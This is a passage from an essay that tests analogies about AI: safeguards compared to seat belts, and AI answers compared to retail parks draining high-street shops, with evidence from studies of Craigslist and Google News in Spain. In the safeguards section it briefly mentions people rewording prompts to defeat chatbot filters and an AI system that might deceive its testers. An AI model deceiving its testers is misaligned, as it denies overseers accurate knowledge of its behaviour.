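|---|---|
| Known | Seat belts save lives, and far more British drivers wore them once the law required it. AI companies already fit safeguards of some kind |
| Unclear | How much harm those safeguards prevent outside the laboratory |
| Presumed | That some AI safeguard works as reliably as a belt, and that companies or users would neglect it without a law |

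As in the car industry, a fairly small number of AI firms make a product that millions of people use, and they compete mainly on things other than safety. But a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a poison protects people other than the user, so it is more like brakes than a seat belt. Unlike a seat belt in a crash, a filter also faces deliberate attempts to defeat it, because people who want a forbidden answer will keep rewording the question until they get one.

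Seat belts succeeded because crashes were common and similar to one another, as some AI harms are. For example, many people ask chatbots about symptoms, so researchers could test whether advising them to see a doctor leads to better decisions. If it does, a regulator would have good reason to require that advice. But seat belts offer very little guidance about an AI system that might deceive its testers or help someone start an epidemic.

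The comparison also leaves out safety devices that worked less well. American cars of the 1974 model year wouldn't start until the people in front had buckled up, and drivers disliked this so much that Congress abolished the requirement before the end of 1974. Early airbags killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes, many of them children, though airbags have saved many thousands of lives. These cases are a good argument for testing a device on all the kinds of people it will affect before making it compulsory, though not a strong argument against safety rules.

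The claim would be weaker if good trials found little benefit from the safeguards, or if people routinely got round them within days. The narrower claim that remains is that governments should require safeguards against common AI harms once trials show that they work, even if users find them a nuisance.

### "AI will do to websites what retail parks did to high streets"

This claim is a prediction, so listing what is known, unclear and presumed matters more. We know that out-of-town stores took trade from nearby shops, and that people click on fewer ordinary search results when Google shows an AI answer above them. It is unclear how much of publishers' lost traffic is due to AI. The claim depends on the presumption that the lost visits will close websites, leaving people who never wanted AI answers with less to read.

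| Likenesses | Differences |
|---|---|
| The newcomer is more convenient for most people | A retail park brings its own stock, but an AI answer relies on what websites have written |
| Small businesses seem to suffer most | A reader can reach a distant website as quickly as a near one |
| One loyal customer can't save a shop or a website | A website can charge its readers or live on donations, which a grocer can't easily do |

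High-street shops closed because they had rent and wages to pay whether or not customers came. News sites funded by advertising are in much the same position, since fewer visits mean less money and they still have to pay reporters. Volunteers who write for Wikipedia, or people who blog about fishing, don't need the income, though they may lose heart if nobody visits. So the comparison works best for commercial sites that answer simple factual questions.

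When the high-street grocer closed, a shopper without a car faced a long bus journey to buy the same food. Distance doesn't matter when a website closes. If another site has the same information, the reader loses little, but if no other site has it, the reader can't get it at all. Retail history doesn't help us estimate how often each will happen.

The first difference in the table may matter most. A retail park can do well after the grocer has closed, but an AI company needs people to keep writing. That might lead it to pay publishers, but it might not, because each company would benefit from writing its rivals had paid for and so has a reason to let them pay.

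The comparison leaves out two cases that are closer to the subject than any shop. Milena Djourelova, Ruben Durante and Gregory Martin studied American newspapers that lost their classified advertising to Craigslist, a website where most adverts were free. The papers that had relied most on those adverts cut newsroom staff and covered politics less. The second case points the other way. Google closed its news service in Spain in 2014 after a dispute about payment. Susan Athey, Markus Mobius and Jeno Pal found that people who had used the service then read about 20% less news, and that small publishers lost visits while large ones were barely affected.

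The Spanish case is weak evidence against the claim because Google News worked differently from AI answers. It showed headlines, so people still had to click to read the story, and it sent readers to small sites they wouldn't otherwise have found. An AI answer often removes the need to click. If Google redesigned its AI answers so that people regularly clicked through to the websites, Spain would become the better precedent.

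Researchers could test the prediction by comparing websites on subjects where AI answers appear often with similar websites on subjects where they rarely do. If both groups were publishing about the same amount three years from now, and keeping as much of it free, that would count against the claim even if the first group had lost far more visits. If the first group had cut its reporting, the Craigslist study would be a better guide than the high street to what readers had lost, because it measured what the newspapers stopped covering.
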